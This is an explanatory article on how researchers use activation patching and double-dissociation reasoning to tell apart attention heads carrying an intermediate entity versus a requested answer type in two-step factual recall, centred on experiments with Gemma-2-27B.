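# Telling apart the requested output type and the intermediate entity in transformer attention heads

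## Two-step factual recall and the parts of a transformer involved

Two-step factual recall means answering a question by combining two stored facts that share an entity the question never names. A person would use it to complete the line "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," with "Ottawa", because Oshawa is in Canada and Canada's capital is Ottawa. The words "Canada" and "capital" do not appear in the line. The example comes from *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* by Hong and colleagues (2025), a study of how Google's Gemma 2 language models solve such puzzles, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026.

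In this puzzle, Oshawa is the source entity, which the question mentions. Canada is the intermediate entity, the unstated link between the two facts. Most papers call it the bridge entity. The output concept is the type of answer wanted, here "capital", rather than a particular capital. Ottawa is the answer. The two solved pairs at the front are in-context examples, and they are the only clue to what the puzzle asks for.

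In symbols, one relation $r_1$ ("belongs to the country of") leads from the source entity $S$ to the intermediate entity $B$, and a second relation $r_2$ ("has capital") leads from $B$ to the answer $T$, so that $T = r_2(r_1(S))$. Hong and colleagues print only $S$ and $T$ in their prompts and leave $B$ out. They collected cities, universities and famous landmarks from more than 40 countries, at least ten of each per country, and asked for either the capital or the international calling code. The intermediate entity and the output concept can therefore vary independently:

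| Source entity | Intermediate entity | Output concept | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oshawa | Canada | capital | Ottawa |
| Oshawa | Canada | calling code | 1 |
| Florence | Italy | capital | Rome |
| Florence | Italy | calling code | 39 |

A model that gets all four rows right must be sensitive to both middle columns. But its correct answers don't show whether it represents the two separately, or in which components. Investigating that requires a rough understanding of how the components fit together.

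### Tokens, layers and heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words, fragments of words or punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still often study, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

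Every layer changes the vectors by adding something to them. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m$ that of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network inside the layer. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another only by adding to it and reading from it. What one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

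An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. Its output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ determine which tokens the head attends to. The model computes them for each prompt, and they can be above zero only for token $i$ and the tokens before it. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which are fixed after training, determine what information the head reads from those tokens and in what form it writes it. A head that attends to "Oshawa" might therefore write a vector representing the name, the country, or something else in the residual stream at that position. We can't tell which from the attention weights alone.

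Elhage and colleagues also point out that the heads in a layer work in parallel and that each adds its own term to the residual stream. Experiments on single heads depend on this, because it lets a researcher replace one head's term and then run the rest of the computation.

The MLP in each layer processes each position separately, so it moves no information between tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2), and then converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another.

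The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last token position. In the Oshawa prompt, that position holds a comma. Only attention heads move information between positions, so they must bring to the comma's position everything the model uses about Oshawa and everything it has gathered from the examples about the kind of answer wanted. Much of the research therefore examines what heads write at the last token, which could be "Canada", "capital", or the finished answer, "Ottawa".

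### Activation patching

The main tool for finding out is activation patching: replacing an internal activation (any vector the model computes along the way) in one run with the corresponding activation from another run, then measuring how the answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two short prompts. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. This is the donor prompt. The researcher then runs the model on the recipient prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one chosen activation, say the output of a single head at the last token, with the saved one. If the model now leans towards "Paris" and away from "Rome", the transplanted activation carried information about the landmark or its location. Repeating the swap for every head or layer gives a map of where that information travels.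 (Many papers call the donor the "source" prompt, which has nothing to do with the source entity.)

The effect is usually a matter of degree. Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 5 logits in the ordinary run and by 1 after the swap. Hong and colleagues divide the drop in the lead by the original lead, averaged over many prompts, which here gives (5 − 1)/5, or 80%. Zero means no effect, and a value above 100% means the donor's answer has overtaken the recipient's.

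The difference between the two prompts determines what the experiment detects. Swapping between the Colosseum and the Louvre traces the landmark, because the prompts are otherwise identical. Heimersheim and Nanda offer another pair, "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of". Here the landmark stays fixed, so a swap traces the part of the model that determines which attribute of the Colosseum to recall. Ablation, a cruder method that deletes an activation by setting it to zero or to an average, is not selective in this way. Deleting a head hurts the answer if the head matters for any reason, including keeping the output in English.

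A positive result is easier to interpret than a null one, because a component can matter even when patching it leaves the answer unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda describe circuits in which the output changes only if two components change together, so patching either one alone has no effect. They also describe backup heads, which partly compensate when another head fails. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged answer to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere, which is not always true.

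### Earlier work on one-step recall

Researchers had a fairly detailed account of how models recall a single fact before they turned to puzzles like the one about Oshawa. Later work has built on that account and qualified it.

Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the model should supply "Apple". They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. In their first experiment, they stopped the last token from attending to the subject tokens ("Beats Music") over a window of several layers. The probability of the answer fell by as much as 60% when the window lay in the middle to upper layers. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this drop occurred when the window lay in earlier layers. So the relation seems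 to reach the last position before the subject does.

They then found that by the upper-middle layers, the vector at the last token of the subject had come to encode many associated terms. For "Iron Man", the words it pointed to most strongly included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Close to half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. The early MLP layers added most of these terms. Switching them off lowered the share of related words by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention.

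The last stage is extraction. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one layer's attention output at the last token pointed most strongly to the word the model went on to predict, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The heads did more than copy, because the right attribute ranked only around 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, and something in the heads picked it out from hundreds of others.

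This account does not fully apply to every model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models and confirmed the role of early MLP layers in the GPT family, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen the earliest attention layers contributed more. Their Qwen results partly conflicted. Restoring early attention activations in a run with a scrambled subject recovered the answer, but severing the same activations did little harm. They settled the conflict with a third test that zeroed the outputs. Still, it would be unwise to assume that early MLPs store facts and later heads retrieve them in a model nobody has checked.

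A second line of work studied prompts that name a country and ask for its capital. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick proposed in 2023 that a model first forms an argument ("France") and then applies an implicit function to it, something like get_capital(X). In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) looked for the components responsible, testing GPT-2 small on prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". They found two heads, head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10, that attend to the country's name and write it at the last position. The country becomes noticeable there in layer 9. In layer 10 the capital overtakes it, and Lv and colleagues think that layer's MLP turns the country into the capital. The same heads mattered whether the prompt contained zero, one or two examples.

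Their evidence for the function is weaker than their evidence for the argument. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Within the plane that contains the "country" and "capital" directions, the MLP's output had a similarity of only 0.361 with the direction leading from the country to its capital. The similarity rose to 0.946 after they subtracted the part of the output that a linear combination of the layer's inputs could explain, so the high similarity depends on that decomposition.

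They also found that head 8 of layer 9, their best example of a head that passes the country along, turned some country names into capitals by itself. A single head can evidently do some of both jobs, so a model may not divide the work between heads as the table above does.

Two-step recall adds a difficulty that was absent from both studies. In "the capital of France is", a head can pick up the country from the prompt. For Oshawa, the model has to produce "Canada" from its stored knowledge before any head can pass it on, and it may not do so at all.

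### Relations in words and relations by example

Researchers pose two-step questions in two formats. The more common one states both relations. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) built 45,595 such prompts, covering 52 combinations of relations, for *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* A typical prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where Stevie Wonder is the intermediate entity and his mother, Lula, is the answer. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) still uses this format to search for heads, with questions in several languages about, for instance, the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country of nationality.

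Models can fail at two-step recall even when the prompt spells out both steps. *MicroLens* (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, on 97 prompts of the form "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered 25 of the 46 prompts about American cities correctly and 30 of the 51 about cities elsewhere. Most of the wrong answers gave the intermediate entity, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich, and others repeated the city. Answering "Florida" suggests that the model has the intermediate entity but fails to apply the output concept to it, although "Florida" may simply be the word most strongly associated with Tampa.

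The second format, used in the Oshawa prompt, shows pairs without stating the relation. Hong and colleagues consider it an in-context version of the Yang dataset. The model must also infer the output concept from the fact that Canberra and Paris are capitals, and infer that the country is the intermediate entity. This is harder, and Gemma-2-27B, the largest model in the study, needed more examples than on one-step puzzles such as country to capital, though it reached high accuracy with 20.

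The prompt format affects what an experiment on attention heads can show. When the prompt contains the word "capital", a head that delivers the output concept to the last token may do little more than copy that word. Bare pairs contain no such word, so the head must be using something the model computed from the example answers. An experimenter can then change the requested type by changing those answers while keeping every source entity the same.

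### What a correct answer leaves open

The correct answer, "Ottawa", doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Yang and colleagues note that a prediction may combine several pathways, from shallow matching of words that often occur together to something closer to stepwise inference. Oshawa and Ottawa are both in Ontario and must appear together on many pages of training text, so a model might go from one to the other without representing Canada in between. Wrong answers don't reveal the pathway either. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that models get two-step questions wrong even when they can answer both single questions, and that the lower layers sometimes represent the intermediate entity but the higher layers don't use it.

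For the Oshawa prompt, we need to establish whether the model represented Canada and used it to reach the answer. We also need to establish which heads carried Canada to the final comma and which carried the request for a capital. We can't determine either from the answer alone, because a model would print "Ottawa" whether it used one head for the country and another for "capital", a single head that delivered both combined, or a head that wrote "Ottawa" directly.

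## What result would tell the two kinds of information apart

"This head encodes the country" can mean three things. It can mean that the country is decodable, so that a researcher can train a probe, usually a linear classifier, to recover it from the head's output. It can mean that the head is selective, so that its output changes with the country and hardly at all with anything else, such as the city or the type of answer requested. Or it can mean that later layers use the country information they get from this head. Only the third helps explain why the model answered "Ottawa", and neither of the first two guarantees the third.

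Suppose a head copies the name "Oshawa" to the final comma. A probe trained on enough city names could recover "Canada" from that output by learning which country each city is in. But the head itself wouldn't be selective for countries, since its output would differ about as much between Oshawa and Toronto as between Oshawa and Florence. Testing the probe on cities outside its training data partly addresses this problem.

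A head's output can also be orderly and yet go unused. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compared how far apart 169 demographic groups were in their real survey answers with how far apart they were inside the language model Mistral-7B. The distances in the output of one head, head 16 of layer 11, tracked the survey distances for all six kinds of group tested. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. Matching the survey distances isn't quite the same thing as selectivity, but it is the same sort of evidence, and here it was a poor guide to whether the model used the head's output.

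Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between what a probe could decode and what affected a model's answer. They trained an image model to count squares and rectangles. In its final layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches' activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did badly, yet moving one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the count from 1 to 2, so information can affect the answer without being easy to decode. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports decodable information with little effect in tiny models with two layers and one head per layer. Probes recovered nesting depth, but deleting the directions they relied on had almost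 no effect.

Showing that a head affects the answer does not show what it contributes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the gap between causal relevance and causal role. They recommend writing down the operation a component supposedly performs, then working out which quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. Two prompts are enough to do this for the country and the answer type.

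### Four possible answers after a swap

Suppose the recipient prompt is a request for the capital of the country Chicago is in, and the donor prompt is a request for the calling code of the country the University of Tokyo is in. In-context examples in each prompt show which type of answer is needed. Without intervention, the model outputs "Washington" for the recipient prompt and "81" for the donor prompt. A researcher then copies one head's output at the last token from the donor run into the recipient run.

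| Answer the model now favours | Intermediate entity | Output concept | Hypothesis that predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | United States (recipient) | capital (recipient) | The head carries neither, or other heads make up for the swap |
| Tokyo | Japan (donor) | capital (recipient) | The head carries the intermediate entity |
| 1 | United States (recipient) | calling code (donor) | The head carries the output concept |
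| 81 | Japan (donor) | calling code (donor) | The head carries both, or it carries the finished answer |

Hong and colleagues call "Tokyo" the type-corrected answer, meaning that it combines the donor's intermediate entity with the recipient's output concept. Neither prompt would produce it on its own. In one of their examples, the recipient ends with Birmingham and its output concept is a capital, while the donor ends with EPFL, a Swiss university, and its output concept is a calling code. The type-corrected answer is Bern. There would be no reason to expect Bern from a head that held a finished calling code, or from a swap that merely disrupted the computation.

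The Chicago example is flawed because the donor prompt contains the word "Tokyo" in the university's name. A head that copies words from the name could make "Tokyo" more likely without carrying any information about Japan. Nagoya University would be a better donor.

The "81" row is also ambiguous because a head that carries Japan and "calling code" as two separate pieces will push the model towards the donor's answer, and so will a head that carries the finished answer. This is true whichever donor the researcher picks, so more swaps of the same kind won't resolve the ambiguity. Telling the two cases apart requires a second intervention, in a later layer. If the head delivered the two pieces, changing the output concept to "capital" in that layer should turn "81" into "Tokyo". If it delivered a finished "81", the same change should not produce "Tokyo", because the head supplied no separate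 country to combine with "capital".

### Varying both factors and scoring every answer

To separate these hypotheses, the donor and recipient prompts must differ in both country and output concept. Suppose the recipient asks for the capital for Houston. If the donor asks for the capital for Nagoya University, only the country differs, and the expected output is "Tokyo" whether the head holds the intermediate entity or the finished answer. If the donor asks for the calling code for Houston, only the output concept differs, and the expected output is "1" whether the head holds the output concept or the finished answer. Each country also has to occur with each output concept across the whole set of pairs. If every Japanese prompt were about calling codes, a head that responded to Japan would look like one that responded to calling codes.

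Once both factors differ, the choice of which answers to score becomes important. Here are some invented logits for two heads, one that carries the country and one that carries the answer type:

| | Washington | Tokyo | 1 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 18 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Swap of the country head | 12 | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| Swap of the answer-type head | 12 | 6 | 16 | 8 |

A researcher who compares only the two prompts' own answers, "Washington" and "81", sees the lead shrink from 12 to 4 in both cases. Both heads therefore have an effect of 67% on the measure that Hong and colleagues use, even though they do different jobs.

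Comparing the scores for "Washington" and "Tokyo" separates the two heads. The country head turns "Washington"'s lead of 8 into a deficit of 4, an effect of 150%, while the answer-type head reduces the lead only from 8 to 6, or 25%. Even that 25% is misleading, because this head brought in no information about Japan. The lead shrank because "Washington" fell further than "Tokyo" did. Hong and colleagues therefore also record the rank of the type-corrected answer among all possible next tokens, which shows whether it rose. Neither measure would identify the answer-type head as such, because that requires a score for "1".

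### The cause and isolation criteria

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the requirement that an intervention change one thing and leave the rest alone. It is a benchmark for methods that search a model's activations for features, which might be single dimensions or subspaces (sets of directions). Its largest category has 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

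If we replace the value of the supposed continent feature in "Paris is in the continent of" with the value it has when the model reads "Tokyo is a large city", the answer should change to "Asia". If we make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French".

Write $A_E$ for the value of attribute $A$ for entity $E$, and $\mathrm{II}(F, x, x')$ for the model's answer to prompt $x$ when feature $F$ takes its value from prompt $x'$. Prompt $x$ asks for attribute $A$ of entity $E$, prompt $x^*$ asks for a different attribute $A^*$ of the same entity, and $x'$ mentions another entity, $E'$. The two scores are

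$$\mathrm{Cause}(A,F) = \Pr\left[\mathrm{II}(F,x,x') = A_{E'}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A,F) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A} \Pr\left[\mathrm{II}(F,x^*,x') = A^*_E\right]$$

where $k$ is the number of attributes and each probability is a proportion of test cases. The overall Disentangle score is the average of Cause and Iso.

Neither score means much without the other, because a feature with no influence gets a perfect Iso and a Cause of about zero. Replacing the whole activation has roughly the opposite result, and its Disentangle score in Meta's Llama2-7B was about 40%. The best method, multi-task distributed alignment search, reached 60% on unfamiliar entities and 66% on unfamiliar prompt wordings. It learns a subspace by training directly on such swaps and penalising side effects. Larger features generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

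None of the five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Changing the feature for country, for example, also changed the language. Language and continent were separable. Huang and colleagues treat such failures as possible evidence about how the model stores knowledge, because a feature with perfect scores may not exist.

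RAVEL transplants facts about an entity but never the question, so it needs some adapting for the Chicago prompt, where the requested answer type is one of the two factors. Let $T(B,C)$ be the answer for the recipient's country $B$ and output concept $C$, and let $B'$ and $C'$ be the donor's country and output concept. For an intermediate-entity head, Cause becomes the share of swaps that produce $T(B',C)$ when the donor has a different country. Iso becomes the share that leave $T(B,C)$ unchanged when the donor has the same country but a different output concept. For an output-concept head, country and output concept switch roles in these definitions. The type-corrected answer tests both requirements in one run, because "Tokyo" appears only if the swap transfers the country but not the request for a capital.

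Later work has kept the criteria but changed how to apply them. *MIB* (2025), a broader interpretability benchmark, describes the task as a small causal model with one variable for each attribute of the city and an answer variable that selects the attribute the prompt asks about. In Gemma-2 2B, swapping the full activation failed to isolate the country, while distributed alignment search succeeded in the middle layers. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses the benchmark's scoring protocol, in which half the test pairs ask about the attribute under intervention. An intervention that changes nothing therefore gets about half the cases right, so a score of 50% isn't a sign of partial success. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) instead weights the training toward the target attribute, sampling pairs about it five times as often as pairs about the others.

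The scores can also vary with the random seed. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same set of features five times with different seeds. The Disentangle score barely changed, but the Cause score varied enough that a gap of less than about 0.075 between two single runs could be noise.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to infer the organisation of the mind from brain injuries. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces their solution to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 discussed the finding that damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell visual patterns apart. If the sense of touch survives the same damage, the result is a single dissociation. Teuber thought this was weak evidence that the temporal lobes specialise in vision, because both abilities might depend on them and vision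 might simply be more fragile. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee, which may prevent running but still permit walking, even though walking also uses the knee.

A double dissociation adds a second case with the reverse pattern. After surgery on his temporal lobes, the patient HM could repeat six digits in order but couldn't form long-term memories of new events. KF, who had a parietal injury, recalled only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Before KF, the dominant theory held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, which fitted HM's case but not KF's.

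For attention heads, the single dissociation is a swap that changes the country but not the answer type. The head may carry only the country, or it may carry both, with the recipient's answer type harder to change because many other heads also supply it. Finding another head whose swap changes the answer type but not the country rules out that answer types are always harder to change.

The two effects also have to cross over. Let $e_B(h)$ be the amount by which swapping head $h$ raises "Tokyo", and $e_C(h)$ the amount by which it raises "1". Crossover requires

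$$e_B(h_1) > e_B(h_2) \quad\text{and}\quad e_C(h_2) > e_C(h_1).$$

Finding that $h_1$ moves the country more than the answer type, and that $h_2$ does the opposite, isn't enough to show that the heads specialise. Davies takes the reason from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. If a single system serves two tasks, and one task withstands mild damage and then collapses while the other declines steadily, a mildly injured patient and a severely injured patient will do better on different tasks, although the same system is damaged in both. Similarly, a weak head and a strong head with the same mixture of information could look specialised if the answer doesn't respond to them in proportion to their strength.

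Even a proper crossover only makes separate components the best available explanation, without proving that they exist. The inference also assumes that the undamaged parts work as they did before, which isn't quite true of a transformer whose backup heads compensate for the damage. Hu and colleagues point out that the amount of compensation varies from prompt to prompt.

### Plaut's objection and heads with mixed contents

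In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced a double dissociation in a neural network that he considered to have no separable components. In the human data, one patient could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. One obvious explanation is that the brain has separate systems for abstract and concrete words.

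Plaut's network had no such systems. It learned to go from spelling to meaning and from meaning to sound for 40 words, with "clean-up" units that pulled a rough meaning towards the correct one. Cutting connections between spelling and meaning mostly impaired abstract words, and cutting connections to the clean-up units mostly impaired concrete words. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains that concrete words had more features of meaning and so made more use of the clean-up units, while abstract words depended more on the direct route. Every word used both sets of connections, to different degrees.

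Chance also affected which deficit appeared. Malharin and colleagues note that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could cause either deficit, and they repeated part of the result in a simpler network. They made ten copies of each of ten trained networks and randomly deleted 10% to 80% of one set of connections. Damage to the connections between spelling and meaning usually hurt performance on abstract words more than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite. Damage to the connections within the meaning layer hurt performance only on concrete words, so even this simple network had developed a partial division of labour.

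Bullinaria doesn't think any of this refutes the older reasoning. Plaut's two lesion sites contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and Bullinaria thinks the only disagreement is over whether to call them modules. That seems right, but for attention heads the disagreement matters in practice. A double dissociation supports the claim that two heads contribute differently, but not the stronger claim that one carries the country and the other carries the answer type.

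If four-fifths of one head's effect came from the country and one-fifth from the answer type, and another head had the reverse proportions, swapping them would produce a clean crossover even though both heads carry both kinds of information. Davies describes the equivalent case for minds, in which two modules both serve two tasks but each task relies more on a different module. To show that a head carries only the country, a researcher has to show that $e_C$ is close to zero for that head over many prompts, not just smaller than another head's $e_C$.

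Large models also have many heads, and the extremes of any large collection look specialised. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism are the tails of a bell curve. Robbani estimated that in the survey study, which had a comparable problem, picking the best of 1,024 heads could produce a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 from noise alone (95th percentile). The remedy there was to choose heads on one part of the data and measure them on another, which works equally well for heads picked by patching.

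A mixed head may still separate the two kinds of information internally, with the country in some directions of its output vector and the answer type in others. The model would then separate the two factors within a head rather than between heads. In that case, swapping the whole output would change both and favour "81", whereas swapping only the country's directions, as RAVEL's methods try to do, would favour "Tokyo".

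## Transplanting a head's output between questions of different types

Hong and colleagues looked for intermediate-entity heads in Gemma-2-27B, which has 46 layers with 32 attention heads each. They reasoned that if a head's output represents the country, it should still do so when transplanted into a different type of question. Moving the output from a calling-code prompt into a capital prompt should then favour the type-corrected answer, which is the capital of the calling-code prompt's country.

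### The puzzles

The geography puzzles come in six types, which combine three kinds of source entity (cities, universities and landmarks) with two kinds of answer. Hong and colleagues prompted ChatGPT for the raw data, then corrected and extended it by hand to get more than 400 source entities of each kind.

ChatGPT sometimes added a city, state or province to a landmark's name. These additions were removed during cleaning to keep the three kinds of source apart. The same couldn't be done for universities, since names like "University of California, Berkeley" include a city. This matters for one of the main results.

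Two examples in the paper contain the wrong calling code (11 for Switzerland and 1 for China). The paper prints both codes correctly elsewhere, so these are probably typos, not errors in the data.

For the main transplants, each prompt had 20 in-context examples followed by the query. The donor and recipient prompts had different examples and different queries. In a shortened illustration from the paper, the donor is "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa," and the recipient is "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence,". The right answer to the recipient is "Rome". After the swap, the model gives considerable probability to "Ottawa", although neither prompt contains "Ottawa" or "Canada" and the donor's answers aren't capitals.

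### Swapping two heads at a time

Hong and colleagues swapped activations at the last token position. They swapped heads in pairs because Gemma 2 uses grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several heads share some of their matrices. In the 27-billion-parameter model, two heads share the matrix $W_V$, which determines what information a head reads from a token, and the matrix that produces "keys", the vectors that are compared with a head's "query" to determine where it attends. Each head still has its own query matrix, so the two can attend to different tokens, but they read the same kind of information from those tokens.

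The notation (24,30;31) means heads 30 and 31 of layer 24. Swapping pairs tended to have stronger effects than swapping single heads, but a successful pair swap doesn't show whether both heads carry the country or only one does.

### Scoring the type-corrected answer

In the notation introduced earlier, the type-corrected answer is $\hat{T} = T(B',C)$, with the donor's country and the recipient's output concept. Hong and colleagues use it in place of the donor's own answer and define the average lead of the recipient's answer, $T(B,C)$, as

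$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{logit}(T(B,C)) - \mathrm{logit}(\hat{T})\right]$$

where the average is over pairs of prompts. They calculate it once for the ordinary run and once for the run with the swap, and report the normalised change:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{normal}} - \Delta_{\text{patched}}}{\Delta_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here is the calculation for three pairs of prompts, with invented numbers:

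| Recipient's answer | Type-corrected answer | Lead before the swap | Lead after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Tokyo | 12 | −6 |
| Rome | Ottawa | 8 | −1 |
| Paris | Seoul | 4 | 1 |
| Average | | 8 | −2 |

The normalised change is (8 − (−2))/8 = 1.25, or 125%. It is above 1 because the average lead has become negative, so the type-corrected answers now have higher logits on average than the recipients' own answers. This isn't true of every prompt, since "Paris" still leads "Seoul". Prompts with a large initial lead also count for more, because the averaging comes before the division. Calculating the change for each pair and then averaging would give about 113%.

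The measure compares only two of the model's possible next tokens, so a value above 1 doesn't mean that the model outputs the type-corrected answer. "Tokyo" could become more likely than "Washington" while both remain far less likely than "81". The lead of "Washington" over "Tokyo" can also shrink because a swap damages the model's information about the United States, without favouring "Tokyo".

Hong and colleagues therefore report the rank of the type-corrected answer among all of Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 possible tokens. They plot the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, 0.1 for the tenth and 0.001 for the thousandth.

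### The heads in layer 24

Hong and colleagues found that a small set of heads had strong effects, and that the pair (24,30;31) had the strongest. This held when the donor and recipient questions were of similar types, and also when both their source entities and their answers differed in kind. The second case is more informative, because a head that carried only the donor's finished answer would not have this effect there.

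In the main example, the donors were university prompts about calling codes and the recipients were city prompts about capitals. Before the swap, the type-corrected answer typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Replacing the output of (24,30;31) moved that answer into the top 10 in at least 73% of cases and to first place in more than 40%.

Suppose the swap only erased the recipient's country, so that the model still favoured capitals but no particular one. The dataset has just over 40 countries, so the donor's capital would rank first among capitals in about one case in 40 and in the top ten in about a quarter of cases. The 73% figure is therefore a little less striking than the jump from the thousands suggests, but the 40% figure is far higher than erasure alone could explain. Recording the rank of a third country's capital after the same swap would test this directly. If "Tokyo"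 rises and "Madrid" doesn't, the heads must have supplied something about Japan.

Picking the best of many heads can also inflate a result, as it did in Robbani's study of survey answers, and Gemma-2-27B has 736 pairs of heads to pick from. But luck is a poor explanation here, because the same pair had strong effects across several combinations of source and answer type, and the change in rank was large.

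In up to 60% of cases, the swap failed to make the type-corrected answer rank first. The model may have kept its original answer because other heads still supplied the recipient's country. Or it may have switched to the donor's calling code, which would mean that the pair carries some information about the output concept. The rank of the type-corrected answer can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for whether the head is selective.

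### Transfers between other types of puzzle

An appendix to the paper contains ten more experiments, each on at least 100 prompts, with other combinations of source and answer type. This table gives the results for which Hong and colleagues state a figure, along with the main example:

| Donor | Recipient | Layers of the swapped pairs | Type-corrected answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, calling code | City, capital | 24 | Top 10 in at least 73%, first in over 40% |
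| University, calling code | Landmark, capital | 24 | Top 10 in about 69% |
| City, calling code | Landmark, capital | 24 | Top 10 in about 66% |
| City, calling code | University, capital | 24 and 35 | Top 10 in about 64% |
| Landmark, calling code | University, capital | 24 and 35 | Top 10 in about 59% |
| City, capital | University, calling code | 24 and 35 | First in about 60% |
| University, capital | City, calling code | 24 and 35 | First in about 50%, at double strength |

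All of these transfers worked to a considerable degree. Among the recipients that ask for a capital, those with universities or landmarks gave somewhat weaker results than those with cities. I would be cautious about reading much into the differences, because with 100 prompts, a figure near 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Even the gap between 73% and 59% is barely larger than chance could produce.

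Transfers from capital prompts into calling-code prompts look at least as strong, but the two groups of figures aren't comparable. Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits, and the measures give each answer only one logit and one rank. If the score for 81 is the score for its first digit, then "8" is also the correct first token for South Korea (82) and China (86). There are only nine possible first digits for a calling code, so an uninformative swap would often put the right digit in the top 10. It would also put the right digit first fairly often, since many European codes begin with 3 or 4. The 60% figure is therefore weaker evidence that a particular country was transferred than the "over 40%" figure for capitals is.

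University names that contain the answer, such as "University of Tokyo", could also inflate the main result, which came from university donors and capital recipients. City donors avoid this problem because the puzzles use cities that aren't capitals, so a name like "Oshawa" doesn't contain the answer. In the two rows of the table with landmark recipients and the same pair of heads, university donors put the type-corrected answer in the top 10 in about 69% of cases, and city donors did so in about 66%. Copying from names can't account for much of the transplant's effect if city donors do nearly as well as university donors.

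### The heads in layer 35 and the strength of the swap

Hong and colleagues identified a second pair of heads, (35,22;23), as carrying the country, and swapped it together with the pair in layer 24 in eight of the ten additional experiments. Swapping both pairs may help by removing a competing signal. After a swap in layer 24 alone, the heads in layer 35 still run on the recipient prompt, so they can attend to the recipient's source entity and write its country at the last token, where it competes with the donor's country.

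The joint results don't show how much the layer 35 pair contributes. It might carry the country independently, or it might mostly repeat what layer 24 has already written. Swapping each pair separately and then both together on the same prompts, and reporting the ranks each time, would make its contribution clearer.

Competition from other heads may also explain why amplifying the donor's activations sometimes makes the swap work better. Hong and colleagues multiplied them by 1.5, 2 or 4 before inserting them. In some experiments, this moved the type-corrected answer into the top 10, or into first place, more often. The best factor was usually around 2. In other experiments, including the transfer from city-and-capital prompts to university-and-calling-code prompts, it made little difference. Larger factors could also reduce the benefit. When university-and-capital donors went into city-and-calling-code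 recipients, the type-corrected answer ranked first around 50% of the time at a factor of 2, but only slightly above 40% at a factor of 4. In the transfer from university-and-capital to landmark-and-calling-code prompts, performance declined beyond a factor of 1.5.

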